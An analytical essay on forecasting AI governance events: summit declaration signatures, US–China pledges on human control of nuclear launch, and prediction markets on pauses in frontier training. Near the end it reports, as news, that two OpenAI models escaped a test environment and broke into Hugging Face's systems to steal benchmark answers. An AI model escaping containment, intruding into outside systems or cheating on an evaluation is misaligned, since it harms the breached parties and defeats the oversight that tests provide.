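With so few past summits, a forecaster might start with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n opportunities, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it happens next time. The United States had signed at both earlier summits, so the rule gives a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75% chance that it would sign in Paris.

The formula comes from assuming that, before any summit, every chance p of a signature between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of two signatures in a row is p², so after seeing them, a forecaster weights each value of p by p². The weighted average of p is ∫p³dp / ∫p²dp = (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

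Laplace's rule of succession gives the United States and Britain each a 75% chance of signing in Paris, because both had signed at the two previous summits. It gives China 50%, because China had signed at one of the two. China then signed in Paris and the other two refused, so the rule ranked the three countries backward.

As an average across countries, though, 75% was fairly accurate. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 (79%) signed again in Paris. Besides the United States and Britain, those that did not were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, as *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford, 2025) noted at the time. The forecaster's main task was to judge whether the United States was still a typical Bletchley signer.

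There was good reason to doubt the 75% estimate, because both American signatures came from the Biden administration and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. One way to allow for this is to count each old signature as a fraction d of a new one, which changes the rule to (2d + 1)/(2d + 2). The estimate falls to 60% if d is a quarter, and to 50% if the old signatures are no evidence of what the new government would do (d = 0).

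Putting the chance of a US signature below 50% required evidence about the new government, and there was plenty. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, began withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and ordered an end to federal diversity programs. The leaked draft praised much of what those orders targeted. A forecaster might judge such a draft three times as likely before a refusal as before a signature. Vance's attendance points slightly the other way, since leaders don't often travel to a summit to reject its main document, and might be 1.2 times as likely before a signature. The last reports, that neither country would sign, might be six times as likely before a refusal.

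A 50% starting chance of a signature means odds of 1 to 1. The odds fall to 1 × 1.2/3 = 0.4 (a 29% chance) after the leak, and to 0.4/6 = 0.067 (6%) after the last reports. The table shows the same calculation for the other starting points.

| Weight on the Biden-era signatures | Starting estimate | A week before | Final hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75% | 55% | 17% |
| One quarter | 60% | 38% | 9% |
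| None | 50% | 29% | 6% |

The three ratios are guesses made with hindsight, and someone forecasting in real time could have defended milder ones. But the starting point matters less as the summit approaches, and even a forecaster who had ignored the election would have been fairly close by the last morning.

This late improvement would hardly have shown up in a score that averages over time, as Metaculus' does. Imagine a question that ran for 467 days, from the end of the Bletchley summit on November 2, 2023, to February 11, 2025. Someone who stayed at 75% throughout would have an average Brier score of 0.56. Someone who moved to 50% on election day, 29% a week before the end and 6% on the last day would average 0.49. Nearly all of that gain comes from reacting to the election, because the final week is only 1.5% of the question's life. (Both start at 75% for simplicity, though there had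 been only one summit to count until Seoul.)

Britain's refusal was harder to foresee. The Labour government had taken office after the Seoul summit but had made no comparable break in AI policy. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, gave one public hint when he told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. A forecaster who gave each country a 25% chance of refusing, and treated the decisions as independent, would have put the chance of both refusing at only 6%. With a 71% chance of an American refusal and a 30% chance that Britain would then refuse too, the chance of both is 21%.

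### New Delhi and the Paris Call

After Paris, the United States had signed two of three summit declarations, so Laplace's rule gives it a (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60% chance of signing in New Delhi. A forecaster who responded to Paris by counting only the current administration's record, one refusal in one summit, would have given 33%. The United States signed, so the forecast from the full record would have had a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.44 from the current administration's record alone.

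The Paris and New Delhi summits differed mostly in the text of their declarations. The New Delhi draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the declaration, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and doesn't mention the United Nations, diversity or existential risk. It covers the environment almost entirely as a matter of energy efficiency. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, observed that the wording on security and industry-led measures matched the Trump administration's positions.

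This draft would have helped forecasters a lot, but it was marked for officials only. The information available to the public suggested the opposite. On February 20, the day before the list of endorsers came out, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that few details of the text were available. The White House official Michael Kratsios had just said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." China was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories.

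The next day, the declaration had 88 signatories, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The US signature didn't contradict Kratsios's speech. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI. Using the speech to predict whether the United States would sign would have confused voluntary cooperation with formal governance.

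The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a harder test of Laplace's rule. In November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries and ten companies had signed it on November 9. The countries included France and Canada but not the United States or China. The United States and China had each signed three of the four summit declarations by then, so the rule wrongly predicted that both would sign, giving each a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 67%.

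Reading the text would have helped somewhat to predict what the United States would do. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. These commitments are still weak, but they are closer to the governance that Kratsios had rejected. For China, the size of the group may be a better clue. China signed the three declarations that had dozens of signatories, but not the Seoul declaration, which had 11, or the Paris Call, which had 16. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and a government that didn't sign may never have been asked.

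The rule's main fault here is that it treats every declaration as a trial of the same kind. A host that wants many signatories can weaken the text until nearly everyone accepts it, so the number of signatures partly reflects how little the text requires. For the next summit, a forecaster should probably start with the rule but be ready to drop it once a draft appears.

### What a refusal says about binding agreements

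Many people saw the Paris refusal as a bad sign for international rules on AI, reasoning that governments that won't sign a statement with no obligations are unlikely to accept a binding treaty. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the summit had revealed deep fractures in AI governance, and the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* called the refusal a blow to hopes for a concerted approach.

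Others thought the two governments were right to reject a weak text. Wildeford, an AI analyst and highly ranked forecaster, was glad neither signed. Wildeford thought the statement was mostly platitudes, spent too much time on AI's energy use, and ignored the risks of misuse and loss of control that France itself had acknowledged at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* counted the British refusal among the hopeful developments. On this view, a refusal might even leave room for something stronger.

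The second reading fits Britain's stated reasons much better than the American ones. If the Times was right, the United States wanted existential risk kept out of the text, so it wasn't refusing to sign because it wanted the declaration Wildeford would have preferred. The New Delhi summit makes this reading less convincing for Britain too. Wildeford had expected India to repeat the mistakes of Paris by default, and the declaration there omitted any reference to frontier AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Britain still signed it, so either the government's standards had changed in a year or it had reasons for not signing in Paris beyond its objections to the text.

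The first reading is also doubtful because a country loses almost nothing by refusing to sign a symbolic document. In a treaty negotiation, each side can offer something in return for what it wants, and the United States might accept limits on AI from China that it would never accept from a conference of a hundred countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh, despite the gloomy diagnosis, thought that American support would be easier to get for agreements narrowly about security. The refusal is therefore decent evidence that this administration dislikes broad, UN-style governance of AI, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a bilateral deal.

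The United States and China both signed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi, but four months later the Metaculus forecast for an AI treaty between them before 2030 was only 12%. Forecasters evidently didn't take the signatures as a sign that a treaty was near.

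## US–China commitments on AI and human control of nuclear launch

In Lima in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint commitment on military AI. Metaculus forecasters had been estimating the chance of a Chinese affirmation since 2021. This is a rare case in which a long-dated forecast on AI missed an event that eventually happened.

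### The 2021 questions

In November 2021 Metaculus opened three questions on whether governments would affirm by 2024 that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. One was about the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which a US administration sets out its nuclear policy (Metaculus, *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions*, 2021). The other two were about public statements by China and by Russia (for Russia, Metaculus, *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize*).

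| Who had to affirm it | Forecasters | Final community prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in its next Nuclear Posture Review | 41 | 78% | Yes, October 27, 2022 |
| China | 78 | 1% | No |
| Russia | 79 | 1% | No |

The American question was by far the easiest to resolve Yes, because the Biden administration was already writing its review and only had to add a sentence, while nothing obliged China or Russia to publish anything on the subject. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the sentence appeared in a paragraph on unintended escalation. It committed the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

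A human in the loop is a slightly weaker standard than a decision made only by humans. If software detected an attack, recommended a response and drafted the order, a president with three minutes to approve it would still be in the loop. Metaculus accepted the sentence despite this difference. In the United States, the human would be the president acting alone, and 101 forecasters on another Metaculus question put a 95% chance on the president still having unrestricted authority to use nuclear weapons by 2030.

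A companion question, Metaculus' *By 2024, will a nuclear-armed state other than the US*, covered the remaining nuclear powers and resolved No. This is odd because in the summer of 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised, in a joint paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control and involvement in decisions on using nuclear weapons. The wording was very close to the sentence that Metaculus accepted a few months later. Perhaps the companion question's criteria required more, or perhaps the administrators didn't know about the paper. A forecaster who correctly predicted the British and French commitment and forecast Yes would have lost points.

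### What the 1% leaves out

The 1% figures are final forecasts, made when the questions had almost no time left. By then, the middle half of the forecasts for China ranged from 0.2% to 1%. Earlier forecasts must have been much higher, and the scores Metaculus published allow a rough estimate of them.

On a question that resolves No, a forecast of p earns 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p)) points, averaged over the question's life. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and a constant forecast of 1% scores 98.6. The community's forecast for China scored 80.1, so the geometric mean of 1 − p was 2^(−0.199) = 0.87, which corresponds to a forecast of about 13%. Its forecast for Russia scored 81.3, which corresponds to about 12%.

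The score doesn't determine the forecast's path. If forecasters assumed a constant hazard rate λ, their forecast p with t years left would satisfy 1 − p = exp(−λt). Over a question lasting T = 2.14 years, λt averages λT/2, and setting exp(−λT/2) = 0.87 gives a hazard rate of about 13% a year. The forecast would then have started at 24% in November 2021 and reached 1% about four weeks before the deadline.

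Other paths fit too, and the calculation assumes that people started forecasting soon after the question opened. Still, forecasters gave China a 1% chance only in roughly the last month of a question that ran for more than two years.

### From a false start to Lima

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on November 15, 2023. Just before the meeting, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang) cited two unnamed sources who expected the presidents to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Such a pledge would almost certainly have resolved the China question as Yes, six weeks before its deadline. The presidents made no such pledge, but they agreed to government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May.

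At a hazard rate of 13% a year, the chance of a Chinese affirmation in the last seven weeks of 2023 was a little under 2%. If a report like this one is 30 times as likely when a pledge is coming as when it isn't, the estimate should have risen to about a third, then fallen back below 2% after the meeting. Forecasters could have reached the final 1% either by following that path or by ignoring the report.

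In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. But in July China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over US weapons sales to Taiwan.

In September about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of AI by militaries. China attended but didn't endorse it, although it had supported a shorter call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. The blueprint covered military AI broadly, but human control over nuclear weapons was reportedly among its themes, so a forecaster could easily have concluded that China rejected that principle.

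On November 16, two months after Seoul, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published nearly the same wording. Both governments also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They didn't define human control or set up any way to verify it, and the statement was not legally binding.

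It's unclear why China accepted in Lima what it had apparently refused in Seoul. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. In either case, the Seoul refusal was weak evidence about whether China would accept the nuclear commitment, much as the American refusal in Paris was weak evidence about a bilateral deal. The 2023 newspaper report was wrong about the date and about drones but right that the nuclear pledge was achievable.

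### Good forecasting or a misread trend

The Lima statement came 321 days after the Metaculus question's deadline. In the forecasters' defense, they only had to estimate whether China would make the affirmation by the end of 2023. It didn't, and they lowered their forecast as time ran out. If they believed in a hazard rate of 13% a year, they would have put a 32% chance on an affirmation within three years of the question's opening, so the Lima statement would not have been much of a surprise.

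The timing also depended heavily on the diplomatic calendar. Commitments like this usually come out of leaders' meetings, and Biden and Xi met in person once a year, in November 2022, 2023 and 2024. The question's deadline allowed for two meetings, and the pledge came at the third. A starting forecast of 24% over two meetings implies a 13% chance at each. With one more year, the starting forecast would presumably have been around 34%, and the question would have resolved Yes.

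The case against the forecasters is that they missed a trend. The United States adopted the principle of human control in 2022, Britain and France joined it, and in November 2023 two unnamed sources told reporters that a joint US–China pledge was near. A forecaster who noticed this should have thought that a pledge was becoming more likely with each passing month. That would have changed a forecast for the end of 2024 a lot, though it might have made little difference to one for the end of 2023.

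The question about Russia supports this criticism. The two forecasts were nearly the same on average, 13% for China and 12% for Russia, although the countries' relations with Washington diverged sharply while the questions were open. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and its arms control contacts with the United States largely collapsed, whereas American and Chinese leaders kept meeting. China made the affirmation in 2024. Russia had an obvious opportunity to do so in November 2026, when its president signed a declaration on nuclear risk with Trump and Xi, but the declaration doesn't mention AI. Forecasters who understood each government's motives should have put the two probabilities more than one percentage point apart. But this is only one pair of questions, and China could easily have held out for longer.

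Forecasts with later deadlines would be the best evidence for deciding between these views. In December 2023, two people could both have given the 2023 question 1%, even if one believed in a constant hazard rate of 13% a year and the other thought China had ruled the idea out. Asked about 2024, the first would have said 12% and the second perhaps 1%, so the Lima statement would favor the first by 12 to 1. Forecasts made just before the 2023 deadline don't separate the two views, because by then almost everyone is near zero. Metaculus asks about US–China treaties with several deadlines, and one more deadline here would have been enough to distinguish them.

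Written explanations from 2022 and 2023 would also help show whether forecasters had good reasons for their predictions. If most wrote that China needed time or a suitable meeting, they had read the situation well, but if most wrote that China would never discuss its nuclear command system with Washington, they were right about the deadline for a bad reason. The average of 13% is slight evidence that most did not think China would never agree, since people who considered the idea hopeless would have lowered their forecasts to 1% much sooner.

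### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch does not limit how much AI is used in the systems that inform the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examined this use of AI in 2022 with a team of Metaculus' professional forecasters, who rank among the top 2% on the site. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) reports the team's median forecasts.

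The main questions were about artificial neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, in the nuclear command systems of the United States and China. To count, a network had to be an essential component in a task such as choosing targets, planning missile trajectories or removing noise from signals. It counted even if it worked alongside older systems that checked its results. Networks used only in wargames didn't count. The network had to be in place by January 1, 2028, but public reporting up to 2038 could establish that it was.

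The forecasters gave a 20% chance for the United States and 15% for China. They nevertheless thought that China was *more* likely to adopt neural networks, because its government had made AI a priority and it had fewer old systems to replace. The Chinese forecast was lower because they doubted that anyone would find out. One forecaster's reasoning went like this:

- **United States:** a 60% chance of adoption and a 35% chance that it becomes public, which gives 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%.
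- **China:** a 70% chance of adoption and a 15% chance that it becomes public, which gives 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%.

If everybody had shared this person's views on secrecy, the median of 15% for China would imply a 100% chance of adoption (0.15/0.15), so the others must have expected Chinese secrets to leak more often. Still, the example shows that a forecast about a secret program can differ greatly from the forecaster's view of the program itself. A reader who took the medians at face value would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

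Both governments could keep the Lima commitment even if the forecast events happened, since using neural networks in nuclear command wouldn't necessarily break it. Forecasters thought the most plausible uses were cleaning up signals and planning trajectories, and a president could still make every launch decision in a system that did both. Choosing targets is a harder case, since a leader who approves a list drawn up by software has only limited control over the decision.

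The same team put a 5% chance on China formally abandoning its policy of never using nuclear weapons first by 2028, and 8% on a Chinese nuclear test. Most of the forecasters thought a test was more likely than 8%, but it might be kept secret, and the question required enough public evidence that one had taken place. They put a 19% chance on a deadly air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces, and 27% on a Chinese military operation in contested territory that killed at least five people. Either could plausibly halt talks on AI for a year or more.

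Wehsener and colleagues set up the project to estimate how likely diplomatic confidence-building measures were to succeed, but its first set of questions covered only dangers and technical trends. Some excellent forecasters therefore never got to estimate the chance of a joint pledge on human control, which the two governments made 26 months later.

### From trade talks to an AI dialogue

US–China contact on AI seems to have mostly lapsed in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the two countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risk that year, and no such talks appear to have taken place. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 but mainly discussed trade.

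They met three more times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, other specialists were more cautious and considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

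By July, according to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were to top the agenda for Xi's September visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Americans had asked for the talks because they feared losing the AI race.

The first session took place shortly before the visit, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. A forecasting question on whether the two governments would hold official AI talks by then could have been disputed, because someone would have had to decide whether an item within a trade negotiation counted. The AI dialogue may also end if the trade talks break down.

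Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. According to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as one of eight outcomes.

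The American text differs from the Chinese text in two ways that would matter to a forecaster, one of which is the timing of the next exchange. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced that the exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives "in November 2026", so a session in October would fit only the American version.

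The White House also called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the whole technology. Forecasters normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans. If someone had written a forecasting question in 2024 on whether the two countries would open formal talks on superintelligence, a literal reading of the White House's announcement would resolve it as Yes, mostly because of the new name.

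### What the two governments agreed in Shenzhen

Describing Washington's aims for the dialogue before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare the best ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

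Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the understanding goes well beyond the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

China's account is quite different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's risks and make sure it always remains under human control. The sentence describes what Xi thinks the countries should do and mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement.

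| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel; next exchange by November | AI dialogue and incident channel; next exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi says AI should always remain under human control |

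Bessent's wording is also loose, mentioning "any military decisions" and then "major military actions" in the same sentence. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

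Trump told NBC in an interview that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't got into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Suppose a question asked whether China would publicly affirm by the end of 2026 that humans must approve major military actions. It would resolve No based on the Chinese text, but it could resolve Yes based on one American official's account if the criteria accepted credible news reports of an agreement. The Lima statement avoids this problem because both governments published it. A question writer who wants a clear result should probably require both governments to publish the commitment.

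The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also met in Shenzhen. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, noted that the promise has no time frame and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. The promise is still a step toward resuming the kind of talks that China suspended in July 2024. The Metaculus forecasters who gave such talks in 2025 a 35% chance may have been roughly right except for the year, as with the Lima statement, though the presidents' declaration only promises talks.

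These developments did not require good relations between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent argued that competition had no bearing on the military understanding. A forecaster who lowers every estimate of US–China cooperation whenever Washington announces new export controls would have been wrong in this case.

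### Forecasting the next commitment

The natural way to calculate a base rate for these commitments is to count meetings between American and Chinese presidents. They met in person seven times from November 2022 to November 2026. Five of those meetings, near San Francisco and in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, produced some announcement on AI. Lima was the only one at which both governments published the same commitment on what militaries may do with AI.

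Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. Laplace's rule of succession gives a (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 67% chance of another AI announcement there and a (1 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 22% chance of another matching commitment on military AI. Both figures are probably too high, because the summit comes less than a month after their previous meeting and, according to AsiaOne, the leaders still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

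The rule gives far too high an estimate for binding agreements. With none reached in seven meetings, it gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 11% for the next meeting, or about 50% over the next six. Neither government is known to be negotiating such an agreement, so the probability for Miami must be close to zero.

In spring 2026, Manifold traders put the chance that the United States and China would adopt a shared AI safety benchmark, a common test for models, by the end of 2027 at 7%. The two governments have since opened a dialogue, and Bessent has said that it should cover testing methods. If that news is twice as likely when a shared benchmark is coming as when it isn't, the odds double from 0.075 to 0.15 and the probability rises to 13%.

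The forecast shouldn't rise much further without more news. Two governments can spend years telling each other how they test models without choosing a common test, and each may worry that a shared benchmark would reveal what its best models can do. Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, which is much easier than agreeing on a benchmark. Forecasters should probably look for named testing bodies on both sides and a date for joint work, since the dialogue would need both before it could produce a benchmark.

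## Pauses on frontier training after the 2023 open letter

None of the US–China commitments so far would slow the training of a new model. The best-known call to do so is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly.

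Nine days after the open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter didn't call for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market. No leading lab announced a pause on frontier training in the following six months, and no government imposed a moratorium.

### Four outcomes that people call a pause

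Forecasts about pauses cover at least four different outcomes:

- A state orders a halt to training. This is the government-mandated pause that the letter wanted as a fallback.
- A state restricts release or access. The developer can't sell a model, or can't sell it to certain people, but can go on training.
- States agree on a moratorium and enforce it together.
- A company pauses its own training or research, for as long as it likes.

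Some kinds of pause are much harder to bring about than others. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, and a government can restrict access to a model within days under existing export laws. Ordering a halt to training would probably require a new law or an emergency power, and an international moratorium would require similar measures in several countries at once. Restricting access might not slow development at all, since a developer can keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

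### Forecasts of state action

Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* was based on the letter's fallback and had a deadline of January 1, 2025. A Yes required an executive order, law or binding agency rule that set a specific threshold for large training runs and restricted runs above it. The terms used the word "moratorium", but a permit requirement was enough, even if it exempted the military. The market would therefore have resolved Yes even if the government had licensed every run that anyone applied for and no run had stopped.

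President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came fairly close to the market's terms. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which companies had to report training runs and share their safety test results but didn't need permission. The market resolved No on January 6, 2025, with 80 traders. One user had commented "I put this at 15-20%", probably about the restrictions, and participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop gave 10% to a similar event. Neither forecast looks unreasonable, given how close the order came.

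In October 2025, 130 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. The government could use that power to keep a finished model off the market, but not necessarily to stop a model from being trained.

The highest of these forecasts is for the most demanding event. In March 2026 nine Manifold traders put 23% on an international moratorium on frontier AGI development before 2034. The terms allow two routes:

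1. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain all adopt the moratorium.
2. A smaller coalition adopts it and commits to enforcing it on everyone else, with sanctions or export controls and credible threats of escalation, which may include cyber or military action.

Either a treaty or a set of coordinated national policies would count, but both need real enforcement, such as chip controls or inspections. The market defaults to No if the intent to enforce is unclear.

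The market's 23% price implies a hazard rate of about 3.4% a year over the 7.8 years to the deadline. The 5% that Metaculus forecasters gave to a US–China treaty limiting AGI implies only 1% to 1.5% a year. A coalition doesn't need China's consent, which could explain part of the gap, but threatening other countries over their training runs seems like a bigger step than signing a treaty with them. The most likely explanation is that the price is too high, because the market has nine traders and its payout is more than seven years away.

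### What the US government did in 2026

By early December 2026, no government was known to have ordered a halt to frontier training, but the US government had intervened in at least three other ways since June.

The first intervention was the June order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that nobody could use either model for several weeks while Anthropic complied with the export controls. Access later returned. The order restricted access to models Anthropic had already released but left the company free to train new ones. The 2023 letter had not asked for this kind of restriction.

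Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led to the Anthropic order. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028. The GPT-5.6 delay may have met that description within about two months of the survey, depending on whether officials issued an order or only applied pressure, and whether a national security concern counts as a safety ground.

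The Metaculus question about veto power has a similar problem because it requires *formal* power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. A government that can reject a model has a veto in practice, so the forecasters who gave the question 9% may turn out to be right under its wording even if the government already has the kind of veto most readers wanted to know about.

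The third intervention concerned cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, according to Reuters' sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. VandeHei also reported a request but said it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

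According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had been slowing AI in a response on December 8. Officials probably did make some request, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

If the reports are right, companies stopped work at a state's request, which is a mixture of a government pause and a voluntary one. It still wouldn't count as a government-mandated pause on frontier training, because the state didn't order it and it covered only one area of research. The NSA is also considering stricter rules, including security clearances for researchers and a requirement that the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these rules would be binding, but even if they were, they wouldn't restrict frontier training.

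Secrecy makes all these questions harder to resolve. The cryptography pauses began in October, but the public didn't learn about them until December. If a government secretly ordered a company to stop a training run, a question on government-mandated pauses could easily resolve No for lack of evidence, as could the questions about neural networks in China's nuclear command.

### The contracts on company pauses

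Events in 2026 gave forecasts of company pauses a real test, and the results depend heavily on the wording.

A Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, could resolve yes only if at least one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was halting *every* training run over some size limit for safety reasons. Even a one-day pause would have counted. The Manifold market's price was 12% when it had 57 traders and 4% when it had 59, presumably later. OpenAI announced its first pause more than seven months after the deadline.

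Kalshi's contract, which opened in December 2024, is much looser. In the short version of its rules, the question is whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI will "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027, with the New York Times as the source. The full terms, in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, cover a pause in training or developing "any model" or in "any other AI research". Evidence can come from the companies' own announcements as well as the newspaper's reporting.

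Read literally, these terms describe something that happens all the time. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a trader who in January 2026 called the question "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. Anyone who trusted the literal reading should have bought Yes at almost any price, but this trader held no position.

Few people were trading the contract. On June 3 the price was 10%, and only $4 had changed hands in the previous day, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the contract at 13% the same month. Kalshi bars employees of the four companies and the newspaper from trading, which excludes the people with the best information.

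The traders were apparently pricing a rarer event, a pause big enough to make headlines. None had occurred in the six full half-years between the 2023 letter and June 2026, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a (0 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 12.5% chance of one in the next half-year. Counting in quarters gives 13%. The market price of 13% was therefore quite reasonable as a forecast of a headline pause, but far too low if the rules were applied literally.

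Manifold also had looser questions. *Will OpenAI pause capabilities R&D voluntarily before 2027?* stood at 16%. *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, also for 2027, stood at 25% with three traders. Under its rules, a "meaningful limitation" on development, including a delayed release, counts if safety is the main stated reason. A major tech company must have a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. As a private company, OpenAI has a valuation but, strictly speaking, no market capitalization, so somebody could argue that a pause by OpenAI doesn't count.

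### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. One was an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and cut off its researchers' access to it.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the pause was for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

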